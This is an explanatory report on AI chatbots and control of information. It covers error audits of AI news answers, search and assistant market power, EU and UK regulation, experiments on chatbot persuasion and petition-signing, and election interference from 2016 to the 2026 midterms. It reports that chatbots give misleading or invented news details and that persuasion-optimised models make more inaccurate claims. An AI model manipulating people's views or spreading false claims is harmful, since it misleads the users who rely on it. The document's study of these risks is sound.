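The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC published the largest audit of AI news answers in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages, and judged about 3,000 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context and whether they separated fact from opinion. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common. 31% of answers had serious ones, such as missing or misleading attribution, and 20% had major accuracy problems, including invented or outdated details. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers.

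The 20% is closer to an error rate than the 45%, which people often quote as one. The judges worked for broadcasters that compete with AI answers for an audience, although they used the kind of criteria any news editor would use. The companies have since replaced the models. NPR's July 2026 test is more recent, but its questions were about known falsehoods, so it can't show whether answers to ordinary news questions have improved.

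Sourcing errors can hurt publishers as well as readers. Şimşek notes that Apple suspended its AI-written news alerts in January 2025 after the BBC complained about false notifications that carried the BBC's name. Google has reportedly tested replacing news headlines in its search results with AI-written ones. In both cases, readers are likely to blame the publisher, even though its editors never saw the text.

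The CMA wants clear links in AI answers so that people can check the information. Links help the few who use them, such as journalists and careful buyers. But if only one to three people in a hundred click, an error in an answer will mislead most of its readers, even when the link beside it leads to the correct report.

### When everyone reads the same answer

A shared source also changes how mistakes are distributed. Suppose 100 grain buyers each have a 5% chance of being misled about the port. If they all read different pages, about five will usually be wrong, and the other 95 will trade on the facts. If they all get the same answer from one chatbot, there is a 5% chance that all 100 will be misled, and otherwise none will be. The average number of misled buyers is the same, but only the second case could move the price of grain. Real chatbots fall somewhere between these cases, because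 they word their answers differently for different users and sometimes contradict themselves.

Gutoreva and colleagues list "oracle-style centralization of knowledge" among the risks of delegating too much to AI. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, by Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google (2026), describes possible future AI archivists that continually sort and reorganise stored information, and so affect what people can still find. It also cites an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of newly published American news articles. A chatbot that summarises three articles may therefore be summarising other models' summaries, in which case its three links would provide less confirmation than they appear to.

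Both papers are arguments about what could happen, and neither measures whether people's knowledge has become more alike. Newspapers have long printed the same news agency reports, but those reports carry the agency's name and use the same words everywhere, so a rival can point out a mistake. An error in an AI answer may appear only once, on one user's screen.

### Does anyone have a monopoly on answers?

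Google is close to a monopoly on search in the UK. The CMA has given it "strategic market status", which means it has substantial and entrenched market power, though the CMA stresses that the status doesn't imply Google has acted anti-competitively. It is unclear whether Google can extend that position from ranking pages to answering questions.

Default placement is one way to do so, because many people use whatever assistant comes with their phone. KGI (2026), a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, pointed out to the CMA that Apple had agreed to use Google's Gemini in its revamped Siri assistant and that an American court had let Google keep paying to be the default search engine. On phones running Google's Android, rival assistants had trouble getting access to voice activation and permission to act in other apps, according to Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper*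 (2026).

Memory may also become a reason not to switch assistants. Marchal and colleagues expect assistants to recall a user's history and preferences over long periods. A buyer whose assistant already knows the mill's suppliers, usual ports and price limits would have to explain these again to a new one. For now that would take an afternoon at most, but it will take longer as assistants learn and do more.

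ChatGPT's growth is evidence against a monopoly. OpenAI built an audience of more than a billion without owning a phone system or a leading search engine, which would have been very hard if Google controlled every way of reaching users. Users can also put the same question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within a minute, usually for free. They can download open-weight models, which are trained models published by their makers, and no company can secretly rewrite a copy that runs on somebody else's computer. But an open-weight model still needs a search engine to find out whether a port closed this morning, so it protects better against a biased model than against a biased search index.

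The evidence of monopoly is strong in search and much weaker in answers. Rival chatbots also make information dominance unlikely, because a company that left the port's closure out of its answers could not stop the others from mentioning it. But this only protects people who ask more than one chatbot, and someone who gets a fluent, plausible answer has little reason to ask another.

Competition between chatbots doesn't replace lost reporting. If the local paper closes, five chatbots may all repeat the port authority's press release about a repair because nobody else has written about it. No company would then control what people learn about the port, but if the authority lied about how long the repair would take, nobody would be in a position to correct it.

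### What the EU and the UK have done

On 3 June 2026 the CMA ordered Google to let publishers keep their work out of its AI features and AI training and fine-tuning without losing their place in ordinary search results. Before the order, a site that blocked AI use risked becoming less visible in search, according to The Tech Portal. Google must also attribute its sources clearly and tell publishers how readers engage with their work. It has nine months to comply in full.

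Google began letting websites worldwide opt out of its AI answers on 31 August. Publishers can't yet leave AI Overviews and stay in AI Mode, and controls for single pages are due by 3 March 2027, according to Digiday's *As publishers await click data, Google’s AI visibility push complicates the opt-out*. Barry Adams, who advises news publishers on search, doubts that many will opt out even with the new click data. A newspaper that leaves on its own loses its place in the answer to a competitor. Google loses very little when that happens, so publishers would have real bargaining power only if many left together.

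The CMA had already added rules on 17 June that affect control of information more directly. Under the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), Google must rank organic (unpaid) results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in AI features. The CMA's *Google search data portability conduct requirement* (2026) obliges Google to help users move their search data to other services for free, which makes switching easier.

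KGI had complained in March that the CMA's proposals would do little to open up distribution. In September the CMA suggested going further, with a screen on Android phones and in the Chrome browser where people would choose a search service. The options might include AI assistants. Google called this unlawful because the CMA had left AI assistants out of its original investigation, according to the news site Elbalad. It also argued that ChatGPT and Claude are already successful, and that they would crowd out smaller search engines and send publishers fewer visits. On 26 October the CMA published the responses to its consultation and was still considering them.

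The EU has taken several measures, but none yet on AI answers themselves. On 16 July 2026 it ordered Google to open Android to rival AI services and to share search data with competitors, as Euronews' *EU orders Google to open Android to rival AI services* (2026) reported. The data include people's searches and clicks, which a new search engine needs in order to learn which pages are useful. AI services with a search function can also get the data. Google has appealed against both orders and asked the EU's General Court for interim relief.

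A week later, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026) found that Google ranked its own shopping, flight, train and hotel services more favourably than others, in breach of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on powerful digital platforms. *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the fine was €460 million and that the finding does not cover AI Overviews.

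In December 2025 the Commission opened a separate antitrust investigation into whether Google broke competition law by using publishers' pages and YouTube videos for its AI services, including its AI answers. The five French organisations filed their complaint on 29 October 2026 to add evidence to this investigation. In July the Commission had asked publishers in a questionnaire whether they would use Google's opt-out and what would influence their decision, CNA reports. Their answers could determine whether the Commission accepts the opt-out or fines Google again.

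## Experiments on how far a chatbot moves opinions

Owning a popular chatbot gives a company little power over public opinion unless conversations with it change what people think. Researchers measure this in randomised experiments. They ask people how strongly they agree with a political statement, on a scale from 0 to 100, have some of them talk to a chatbot that argues for it, and then ask everyone again. The persuasion effect is the difference between the average final answer of the people who talked to that chatbot and the average final answer of a control group. For example, if the chatbot argues for a new tax and the averages are 58 and 50, the effect is 8 points. This average doesn't show whether everyone moved a little or a few people changed their minds completely.

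### Three large studies

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. They collected 76,977 responses on 707 political issues. The treatment group spent an average of nine minutes exchanging messages with a model instructed to persuade them of a particular position. The control group had no persuasive conversation. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, and three other leading models moved them by between 8.6 and 10.5 points. Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive, respectively, than a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the initial effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

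Science published that study in December 2025, the same month Nature published one on voters by Hause Lin and colleagues. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to an AI that argued for one of the two main candidates in the 2024 American presidential election, the 2025 Canadian parliamentary election or the 2025 Polish presidential election, according to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. Since everybody heard a case for one candidate or the other, the natural comparison is between people who heard opposite cases.

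American participants moved a couple of points towards the candidate the AI favoured, Scientific American reports. David Rand, one of the researchers, said the effect was not huge but was substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements. The results were more striking among about 1,500 participants in Canada and 2,100 in Poland, and many people still felt persuaded a month later. The American effect was probably smaller than the British ones because most Americans had firm views on Kamala Harris and Donald Trump, whereas few people have thought hard about all 707 policy issues.

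Unlike the previous two studies, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who persuade for a living, in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, each participant outside the control group discussed one of ten British policy issues with either an AI or a human persuader, in a text chat that usually lasted about 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants which they were talking to. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

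The human persuaders had plenty of help. The debaters, including four world champions, voted on which positions everyone would argue for and were paid for about eight hours of research. The best performers in most groups could win £1,000. Debaters who returned for another round also got a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

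| Human persuaders | Experience or preparation | Persuasion effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | About 10,000 career conversations each | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | Roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | Research and practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | Two further four-hour sessions with the coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

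The AI's effect was about 13 points, larger than the estimated effect of any of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader.

Most of the effect did not last. In September 2026 the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again, typically ten months after their conversation. The AI's effect on them had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The AI was still ahead, but by only 1.5 points.

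### Why the models persuaded people

On average, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. To test whether length and speed explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the models write replies of about 55 words and wait 92 seconds before sending them. These models were as persuasive as the coached debaters.

With shorter replies, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups of humans and models, those that made more claims changed opinions more. It isn't clear why. Each claim might persuade people a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a person cares about, or people might take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

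The rules of the experiment probably exaggerated the gap between AI and professionals. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to stop the human persuaders from using AI-written text, and the persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers could send far more facts per minute than these debaters did.

The 2025 study also points to facts as the main source of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the models one of eight instructions. An instruction to provide facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's own views before arguing, two techniques from the literature on persuasion, both did worse than the basic instruction.

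Training a model specifically to persuade helped too. The researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations had no clear effect on how persuasive they were.

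Larger models were more persuasive, but training mattered more than size. The researchers estimate that ten times as much computing power would add 1.6 points. The two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points, though they were about the same size and OpenAI had changed only their later training. An outside operator with a modest budget could therefore have a persuasive model of its own.

### How little personalisation added

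Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* that messages GPT-4 wrote using participants' personal data were on the whole no more persuasive than generic ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) reached much the same conclusion about messages on controversial American issues in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. Many people had expected AI to persuade by tailoring its arguments to each listener's age, politics and fears.

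Critics warned against reading too much into the 2024 result, and the researchers agreed. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) pointed out that they had tested one model with one kind of instruction, and that better methods might find an advantage from personalisation. The much larger 2025 experiments found a small one. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models people's initial opinions and their reasons for holding them, and in some versions also details such as age, education and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point.

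This finding supports the 2023 argument by Simon, Altay and Mercier that there was little evidence for the power of personalised messages. It is weaker evidence about an assistant with years of information about its user, because the models in these experiments had only a short questionnaire. A model without prior data can still adapt to what the person has just written, so even the generic versions were personal to some extent.

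### More persuasive and less accurate

A separate model with web search checked 466,769 of the models' claims and rated 81% as accurate. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. But accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the effect on opinions reached 15.9 points, and almost 30% of claims were inaccurate.

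False claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it was no more persuasive than when it had the ordinary instruction to use facts. The false claims seem more like a by-product of making as many claims as possible, since a model that has run out of solid evidence can still add weaker claims.

People were also bad at noticing false claims. In the comparison with experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up. Participants felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. Someone who wants to persuade people therefore gains little by lying on purpose, but also has little reason to take time to check the facts. Accuracy depends mainly on the companies and operators that run the models. In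 that study, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

In a commentary on the study of voters, quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warned that gaps in models' knowledge can make their errors uneven, even when the models are instructed to be truthful. If a model makes more false claims for one candidate than for the other, its users get a biased picture, even though nobody intended it.

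### From one conversation to a million people

An effect of several points on each participant can still be a tiny effect on a country. The average change across a population is a product of three numbers:

average change = share of people reached × effect per conversation × share of the effect that remains

Suppose that 5% of a million people talk to a persuasive chatbot and each moves 3 points, slightly more than in the American election experiment. If nobody else moves, the average change across the million is 0.15 points. If a third of the effect is left after a month, that average falls to 0.05 points.

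| Scenario | People reached | Effect per conversation | Share that remains | Average change at once | Average change later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5% | 3 points | One third | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Ten months later | 5% | 3 points | One seventh | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Much more persuasive AI | 5% | 13 points | One third | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Few people reached | 0.1% | 3 points | One third | 0.003 | 0.001 |
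| Half the population reached | 50% | 3 points | One third | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Half reached by a much more persuasive AI | 50% | 13 points | One third | 6.5 | 2.2 |

Doubling any of the three numbers doubles the result, so the one that could plausibly vary most matters most. The measured share of the effect that remained ranged from about a seventh after ten months to 42% after one month, a factor of three. Effects ranged from about 2 to 13 points, a factor of six or seven. Reach could range from a few hundred people who answer a fake account to half the adults in a country, a factor of tens of thousands or more. Most operators would therefore gain much more from finding more people to talk to their chatbot than from improving its arguments.

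Someone who moves from 20 to 23 on the scale is still opposed, and only people near the middle are likely to switch sides. A change of 0.15 points therefore doesn't mean that 0.15% of voters switch. A few people switching could matter in a very close contest, but the calculation can't predict an election result.

Repeated conversations could make the effect larger. Suppose that each month's conversation adds 3 points and that two thirds of the total effect fades before the next one. The total after each conversation would rise from 3 points to 4, then to about 4.3, and level off at 4.5. This assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, which is doubtful if the chatbot has already used its best arguments. On the other hand, the fading may slow over time, since a steady loss of two thirds a month would leave practically nothing after ten months, and in the comparison with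 experts about a seventh of the effect remained. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations among the subjects that still need testing.

### Outside the survey

Researchers paid the participants in the British experiments, and ordinary people may not sit through a long political argument with a chatbot. In the 2025 study, participants stayed for seven exchanges on average, even though they could have left after two and kept the same fee. But they had already agreed to take part in a survey, which is a bigger step than reading a stranger's message on a social network. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that conversations of this length would be hard to reproduce elsewhere.

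The objection is strong against an outside operator who has to attract an audience, but much weaker against a chatbot that people already consult, such as ChatGPT, because users start the conversations themselves and some ask about politics. The researchers also cite evidence that ordinary exchanges with general-purpose chatbots can shift political views. Still, users notice blatant steering, as they did with Grok, so the owner would probably have to accept a smaller effect per conversation to influence an enormous number of users.

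People may be persuaded by a chatbot even when they know it is a machine. Lin's participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia, and their views still shifted. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a study in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Laws that rely on such labels may therefore do little to protect people.

In real campaigns, opponents argue back. If one side's chatbot moves 5% of people 3 points in one direction and the other side's moves 4% of people 3 points in the opposite direction, and the effects simply subtract, the average change is 0.15 minus 0.12, or 0.03 points. None of the three studies had an AI on each side competing for the same person, so they don't show whether opposing effects do subtract. The last speaker might have an advantage, or people might give up on the subject.

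For opposing campaigns to cancel out, both sides also need access to good models. Even then, power may pass to the companies that supply the models, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for. People who ask only one chatbot may never hear the other side, which would bring its owner closer to information dominance than the most persuasive campaign could.

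The experiments also leave out simple questions of fact. People who already have an opinion about taxes need persuading, but the flour mill's buyer has no opinion about whether the grain port is open and may believe a single sentence. So even if a chatbot has only a small effect on political attitudes, a false answer about a port, a bank or a share price could still do serious damage.

### Opinions and actions

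People can report a different opinion in a survey without acting any differently. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI also affects behaviour in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. In experiments with 14,779 British adults, chatbots asked people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing meant going to another website and entering a name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with people who had chatted to an AI about something neutral.

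The researchers found no correlation between how much a version of the chatbot changed opinions and how many signatures it got, either across 15 versions in the first experiment or across eight in the second, although with so few versions they could have missed a moderate correlation. Filling the conversation with facts about the issue was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, at 16.2 points, and a mixture of all the strategies was the most effective, at 23.7.

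One reason may be that the two effects involved different people. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it but needed prompting to sign. Experiments that measure only opinions could therefore miss much of what AI can do for a campaign that wants its own supporters to act.

The results were similar for donations. In the last of the experiments with human experts, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 to divide, and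 neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how they divided it.

These results show that a chatbot can change what people do as well as what they think, but participants gave up little. A signature takes a minute, and the donation came out of money that participants had just received. Neither study tested an act with serious consequences for the person, such as changing suppliers or moving savings out of a bank. However, a one-off act doesn't need a lasting change of mind, since a signature stays on a petition even if the signer loses interest the next day.

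### What rulers might do with cheap persuasion

The canvassers in these experiments earned £140 an hour, and a chatbot can hold thousands of conversations at once for much less. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) uses a mathematical model to find what public opinion a ruling group would want if it could change people's views cheaply. In each period the group prefers one of two policies, depending on events it cannot foresee, and it needs the support of at least half the public to carry that policy out. Each extra point of change in opinion costs the group more than the one before.

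Suppose the cost of moving public opinion is the square of the number of percentage points moved. A government wants a grain tariff this year, and 80% of the public supports one. Next year there is an even chance that it will want to abolish the tariff, which would require support to fall to 50%. If it waits, it may have to move opinion by 30 points, at a cost of 900, so its expected cost is 450. If it lowers support to 70% now, it pays 100 and has an even chance of paying 400 next year, for an expected total of 300. As long as getting its way is worth more than the cost, the government does best by weakening support for a policy it currently wants.

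Kunievsky proves that in this two-period model a single ruling group never moves the public further from an even split. He calls this tendency a "polarization pull", and cheaper persuasion speeds it up. Polarisation here means only that the two sides are close to equal in number, so the result does not imply that they dislike each other more.

The result changes when rivals take turns in power. An evenly split public is also cheap for the next government to win over, so the current government has a reason to build a majority too large for its rival to overturn. Kunievsky finds that cheaper persuasion can in this case either increase or reduce polarisation, depending on where opinion starts and how strong each incentive is.

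The argument holds under its assumptions, but one of them is that opinion stays where the government has put it until somebody pays to move it again, which fits the experiments badly. If most of the change fades within ten months, as it did among the British participants, support for the tariff in the example would drift back towards 80% before the government needed the lower figure. The government would have to keep paying to hold opinion in place, so preparing the public in advance would be worth much less.

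## The 2024 elections and Romania's annulled vote

Researchers can't assign voters in a real election to see foreign propaganda, the way they can assign people in a survey to argue with a chatbot. They have to compare voters who happened to see more propaganda with voters who saw less. One detailed comparison covers the 2016 American election, before generative AI, when staff at Russia's Internet Research Agency wrote the posts themselves.

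### What Russian posts did in 2016

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) linked survey answers to the Twitter feeds of 1,496 Americans. YouGov questioned them in April 2016 and again just before the election, then asked afterwards how they had voted. The researchers collected eight months of posts from every account the respondents followed, 1.2 billion in all, and picked out those from accounts that Twitter had identified as part of foreign campaigns.

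An estimated 32 million American users could have seen at least one Russian post, but 10% of users accounted for 98% of the exposure. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians. The median user had none. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents, so the campaign mostly reached people who already favoured Donald Trump.

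People with more Russian posts in their feeds did not move towards Trump's positions on eight policy issues or see the two candidates as further apart. On voting, the central estimate was a shift of 0.18 percentage points against Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points against him to 0.78 points in his favour. The upper end is about the size of his 0.77-point lead in Wisconsin, and Hillary Clinton would have had to overturn his leads in other states too. However, the estimate covers only Twitter users, about 21% of American adults. If the posts affected nobody else, even a shift of 0.78 points among users would be about 0.16 points among all adults.

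The study did not randomly assign who saw the posts, and the researchers knew what appeared in users' feeds but not what they read. Exposure was heaviest among committed Republicans, so the result is a poor guide to how the same posts would have affected undecided voters. The study also leaves out Facebook and the leak of stolen Democratic Party emails, which reached voters through ordinary news reports.

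### Forecasts and counts for 2024

By 2024 the worry had shifted to AI. Nearly half the world's population could vote in elections in 2023 and 2024. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe short-term global risk. *Don't Panic Yet*, a later review of the evidence, quotes a forecast of a "tech-enabled Armageddon".

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, identified only 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during the British general election, and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined, according to Europarabct. An earlier count by the institute, described in King's College London's *AI enabled influence operations*, found AI interference in 19 of 112 national elections held since January 2023 or due in 2024. Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* reports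 that the American campaign had far more viral AI disinformation than the European ones, though the institute still called the amount moderate.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* examined every case in a worldwide database compiled by the magazine WIRED. In half of the 78 cases, nobody had tried to deceive voters. A Californian candidate with laryngitis, for instance, openly used a clone of his voice to read messages he had typed. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, the researchers estimated that producing something similar with actors, voice impersonators or photo editors would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

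That helps explain why "cheap fakes", made with ordinary editing or staging, were more common than deepfakes. They appeared seven times as often in one collection of falsehoods about the American election, and more than 20 times as often in Bangladesh. In India, somebody cut the word "not" from a genuine video of the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. AI would have saved the editor very little effort, and it would not have helped the video reach an audience.

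Politicians can spread false claims without AI because reporters carry their statements to millions of people, many of whom believe them out of trust in the speaker. Stockwell, in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, contrasts the small volume of misleading AI content with false statements by politicians and influencers, and notes that people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with them. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, AI did not drive either of two major false stories in the last weeks of the American campaign, that immigrants were eating pets and that the federal disaster agency was mishandling hurricane relief.

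These counts may miss AI-written comments that pass for a neighbour's opinion, because such comments attract less attention from fact-checkers than deepfakes of famous people. The counts also cannot show how many votes the fakes changed. Stockwell's conclusion that there is no conclusive evidence of a meaningful effect on any result in 2024 is therefore weaker than a finding of no effect.

### How Romania came to annul an election

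On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a little-known nationalist, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with about 23% of the vote. Pollsters had not detected his support, and the usual explanation for his win was a campaign on TikTok, as European Pravda's *ЕС отметил сотрудничество TikTok в расследовании относительно выборов в Румынии 2024 года* (2026) recounts. The Constitutional Court at first upheld the result.

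On 4 December President Klaus Iohannis declassified summaries from the intelligence services and the interior ministry. According to the documents, about 25,000 TikTok accounts that promoted Georgescu had become very active in the two weeks before the vote. One TikTok user had paid $381,000 in a month to people who promoted Georgescu, although the candidate had declared no campaign spending. The documents described similarities to Russian operations in other countries but contained no direct proof that Russia had organised this one.

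The court annulled the whole election on 6 December, two days before the run-off, in which Romanians abroad had already started voting. Its reasons included undeclared campaign money and the non-transparent use of digital technologies and AI.

In March 2025 the electoral bureau rejected Georgescu's candidacy for the rerun, and his supporters' protests in Bucharest turned into clashes. George Simion, leader of the nationalist party AUR, won the first round on 4 May with about 41% of the vote. Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, beat him in the run-off two weeks later with about 54%.

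### What investigators have established

There is good evidence of coordination. TikTok disclosed in 2025 that a network of 27,217 accounts had used a seller of fake engagement to promote AUR and Georgescu with mass comments, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026). But the article dates the activity to December 2024, so it doesn't show how much the network did before the first-round vote. The accounts also reveal little about who was behind them, because sellers of fake engagement work for anyone who pays.

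The evidence of Russian direction is much more disputed. *Comisia Europeană* (Dima, 2026) describes a US House Judiciary Committee report, according to which TikTok told the European Commission that it had found no evidence of a coordinated Russian campaign for Georgescu. TikTok had an interest in saying so, because the Commission was investigating it. The committee was accusing the Commission of censorship. President Dan replied that Russian interference had not been limited to one platform and that the annulment rested on the assessments of Romania's own security institutions.

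TikTok's denial is also limited because the company can see which accounts act together but can't necessarily see who hired the people running them. The money might not have been foreign. In December 2024 the Romanian investigative site Snoop reported that tax investigators had traced the funding of one influencer campaign to the National Liberal Party, a member of the governing coalition. The campaign ended up helping Georgescu, but the party denied that it had meant to help him.

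The criminal cases against Georgescu mostly concern other things. Prosecutors indicted him in September 2025, with the mercenary leader Horațiu Potra and 20 others, over an alleged plan to destabilise the country. Antena 3 CNN's *Lovitură pentru Călin Georgescu* reports that, according to the prosecutors, the group made the plan at a farm just after the annulment. If so, the plan can't have affected the first round. *Călin Georgescu, discurs despre credință și libertate la Curtea de Apel București* (Dima, 2026) reports that the trial was still under way on 2 December 2026.

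A separate fraud case concerns about €1.1 million that a businessman says he paid as a guarantee for a loan he never received. Of this, €100,000 was allegedly meant for Georgescu's campaign, according to Mediafax's *Călin Georgescu află astăzi dacă va fi mutat în arest la domiciliu*. If a court accepts the allegation, it will be evidence of hidden campaign money, but not that the money came from Russia.

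The European Commission opened its case against TikTok in December 2024 under the Digital Services Act, which it has also used against X. It suspects that TikTok did too little to limit risks to the election from its feed algorithm and from political advertising. In October 2026 the case was still open, and the sources quoted in Digi24's *România a transmis „date confidențiale” la Bruxelles* expected it to end late that year or early in 2027. TikTok could be fined up to 6% of its turnover. A decision against the company would establish that its precautions were inadequate, but not who ran the campaign.

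Because of the delay, the European Parliament was drawing lessons from Romania's case before investigators had finished explaining it. In September 2026 it voted by 420 to 220 for recommendations against foreign interference that used Romania as an example, according to Mediafax's *Cum vrea UE să oprească un nou „caz Romania”* (2026). Digi24's *Bruxelles-ul, îndemnat să publice ancheta privind anularea alegerilor* (2026) reports that on the same day Nathalie Loiseau, who chairs the committee responsible, called on the Commission to publish its findings.

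The court's wording on AI goes further than the published evidence. Paid influencers, bought comments and fake accounts all existed before language models. AI's clearest role was in ranking, because TikTok's feed algorithm shows people videos from accounts they don't follow. Bought comments may have pushed videos up people's feeds, as the fox8 network's fake discussions did with posts on Twitter. TikTok's internal data could show how often that happened to videos about Georgescu.

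Nobody has shown how many votes the campaign changed. Georgescu finished nearly four percentage points ahead of the third-placed candidate. If the voters the campaign won for him would otherwise have stayed at home, the campaign needed to win him about one in six of his votes to get him into the run-off. If they would all have voted for the third-placed candidate, one in twelve would have been enough.

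Either figure is far above anything Eady and colleagues found for the 2016 US election, but almost every American already had an opinion about Trump and Clinton, while many Romanians had yet to hear of Georgescu. In a crowded first round, being seen by millions of people could matter more than changing their minds. However, Simion won 41% in the rerun, when TikTok had already assigned 120 experts to it, which suggests that much of the demand for a nationalist candidate was real, although anger at the annulment may also have won him votes.

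### The American midterms of November 2026

In October 2026, The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* repeated the kind of warning that had preceded the 2024 elections. This time campaigns did use AI heavily. According to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified nearly 300 AI-generated advertisements, mostly from Republican sponsors, with more than $187 million spent promoting them. Comparable spending in 2024 was about $50,000.

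One advertisement showed the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed laughing at a card that read "Celebrate 9/11", and another showed the Democrat James Talarico defacing a Bible. Researchers and campaign strategists thought many of the scenes were too absurd to believe. Both men won on 3 November, in a Democratic landslide that many polls had predicted. They might have won by more without the advertisements, so the landslide doesn't prove that the advertisements had no effect.

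Fake accounts were numerous but drew few views. Cyabra, a company that sells social media monitoring, studied about 274,000 posts on six races between 31 August and 19 October. It judged that roughly one post in nine was inauthentic, but real users accounted for 99.8% of views on X, according to UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections*, a second-hand account of a New York Times report. If the one-in-nine figure, which covers four platforms, also holds for X alone, the average fake post there got about one sixtieth as many views as a real one. Cyabra could not determine who ran the accounts and found no evidence that they changed votes.

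Foreign operations had the same difficulty. The research firm Graphika found that three groups of accounts linked to China got most of their attention from their own circles. Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian operation, published more than 150,000 posts on X in an early October campaign aimed at the United States, Israel and the coming French election. CNA reports that American intelligence agencies judged the foreign efforts minimal overall.

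However, fewer people were looking for interference than in earlier elections, so some operations may be discovered only later. The federal government cut back its election protection teams in 2025, and *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes weaker cooperation between federal agencies, the states and technology companies.

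These counts also leave out the answers voters got from chatbots and AI summaries. The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections* reports that about two in five voters surveyed by a foundation of American political consultants had received election information from an AI search summary, though only 1% considered AI their most credible source. Campaigns have begun to pay for advice on influencing these answers.

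### Changed votes or lost trust

Eady and colleagues suggest that Russia's 2016 campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked. Years of argument over the campaign fed doubts about Trump's legitimacy and may have made people more willing to believe claims of fraud in 2020. Alarm about AI could do similar damage. Stockwell reports that during the 2024 British election campaign, people accused a real candidate of being fake because his profile picture looked AI-edited, and he received online abuse.

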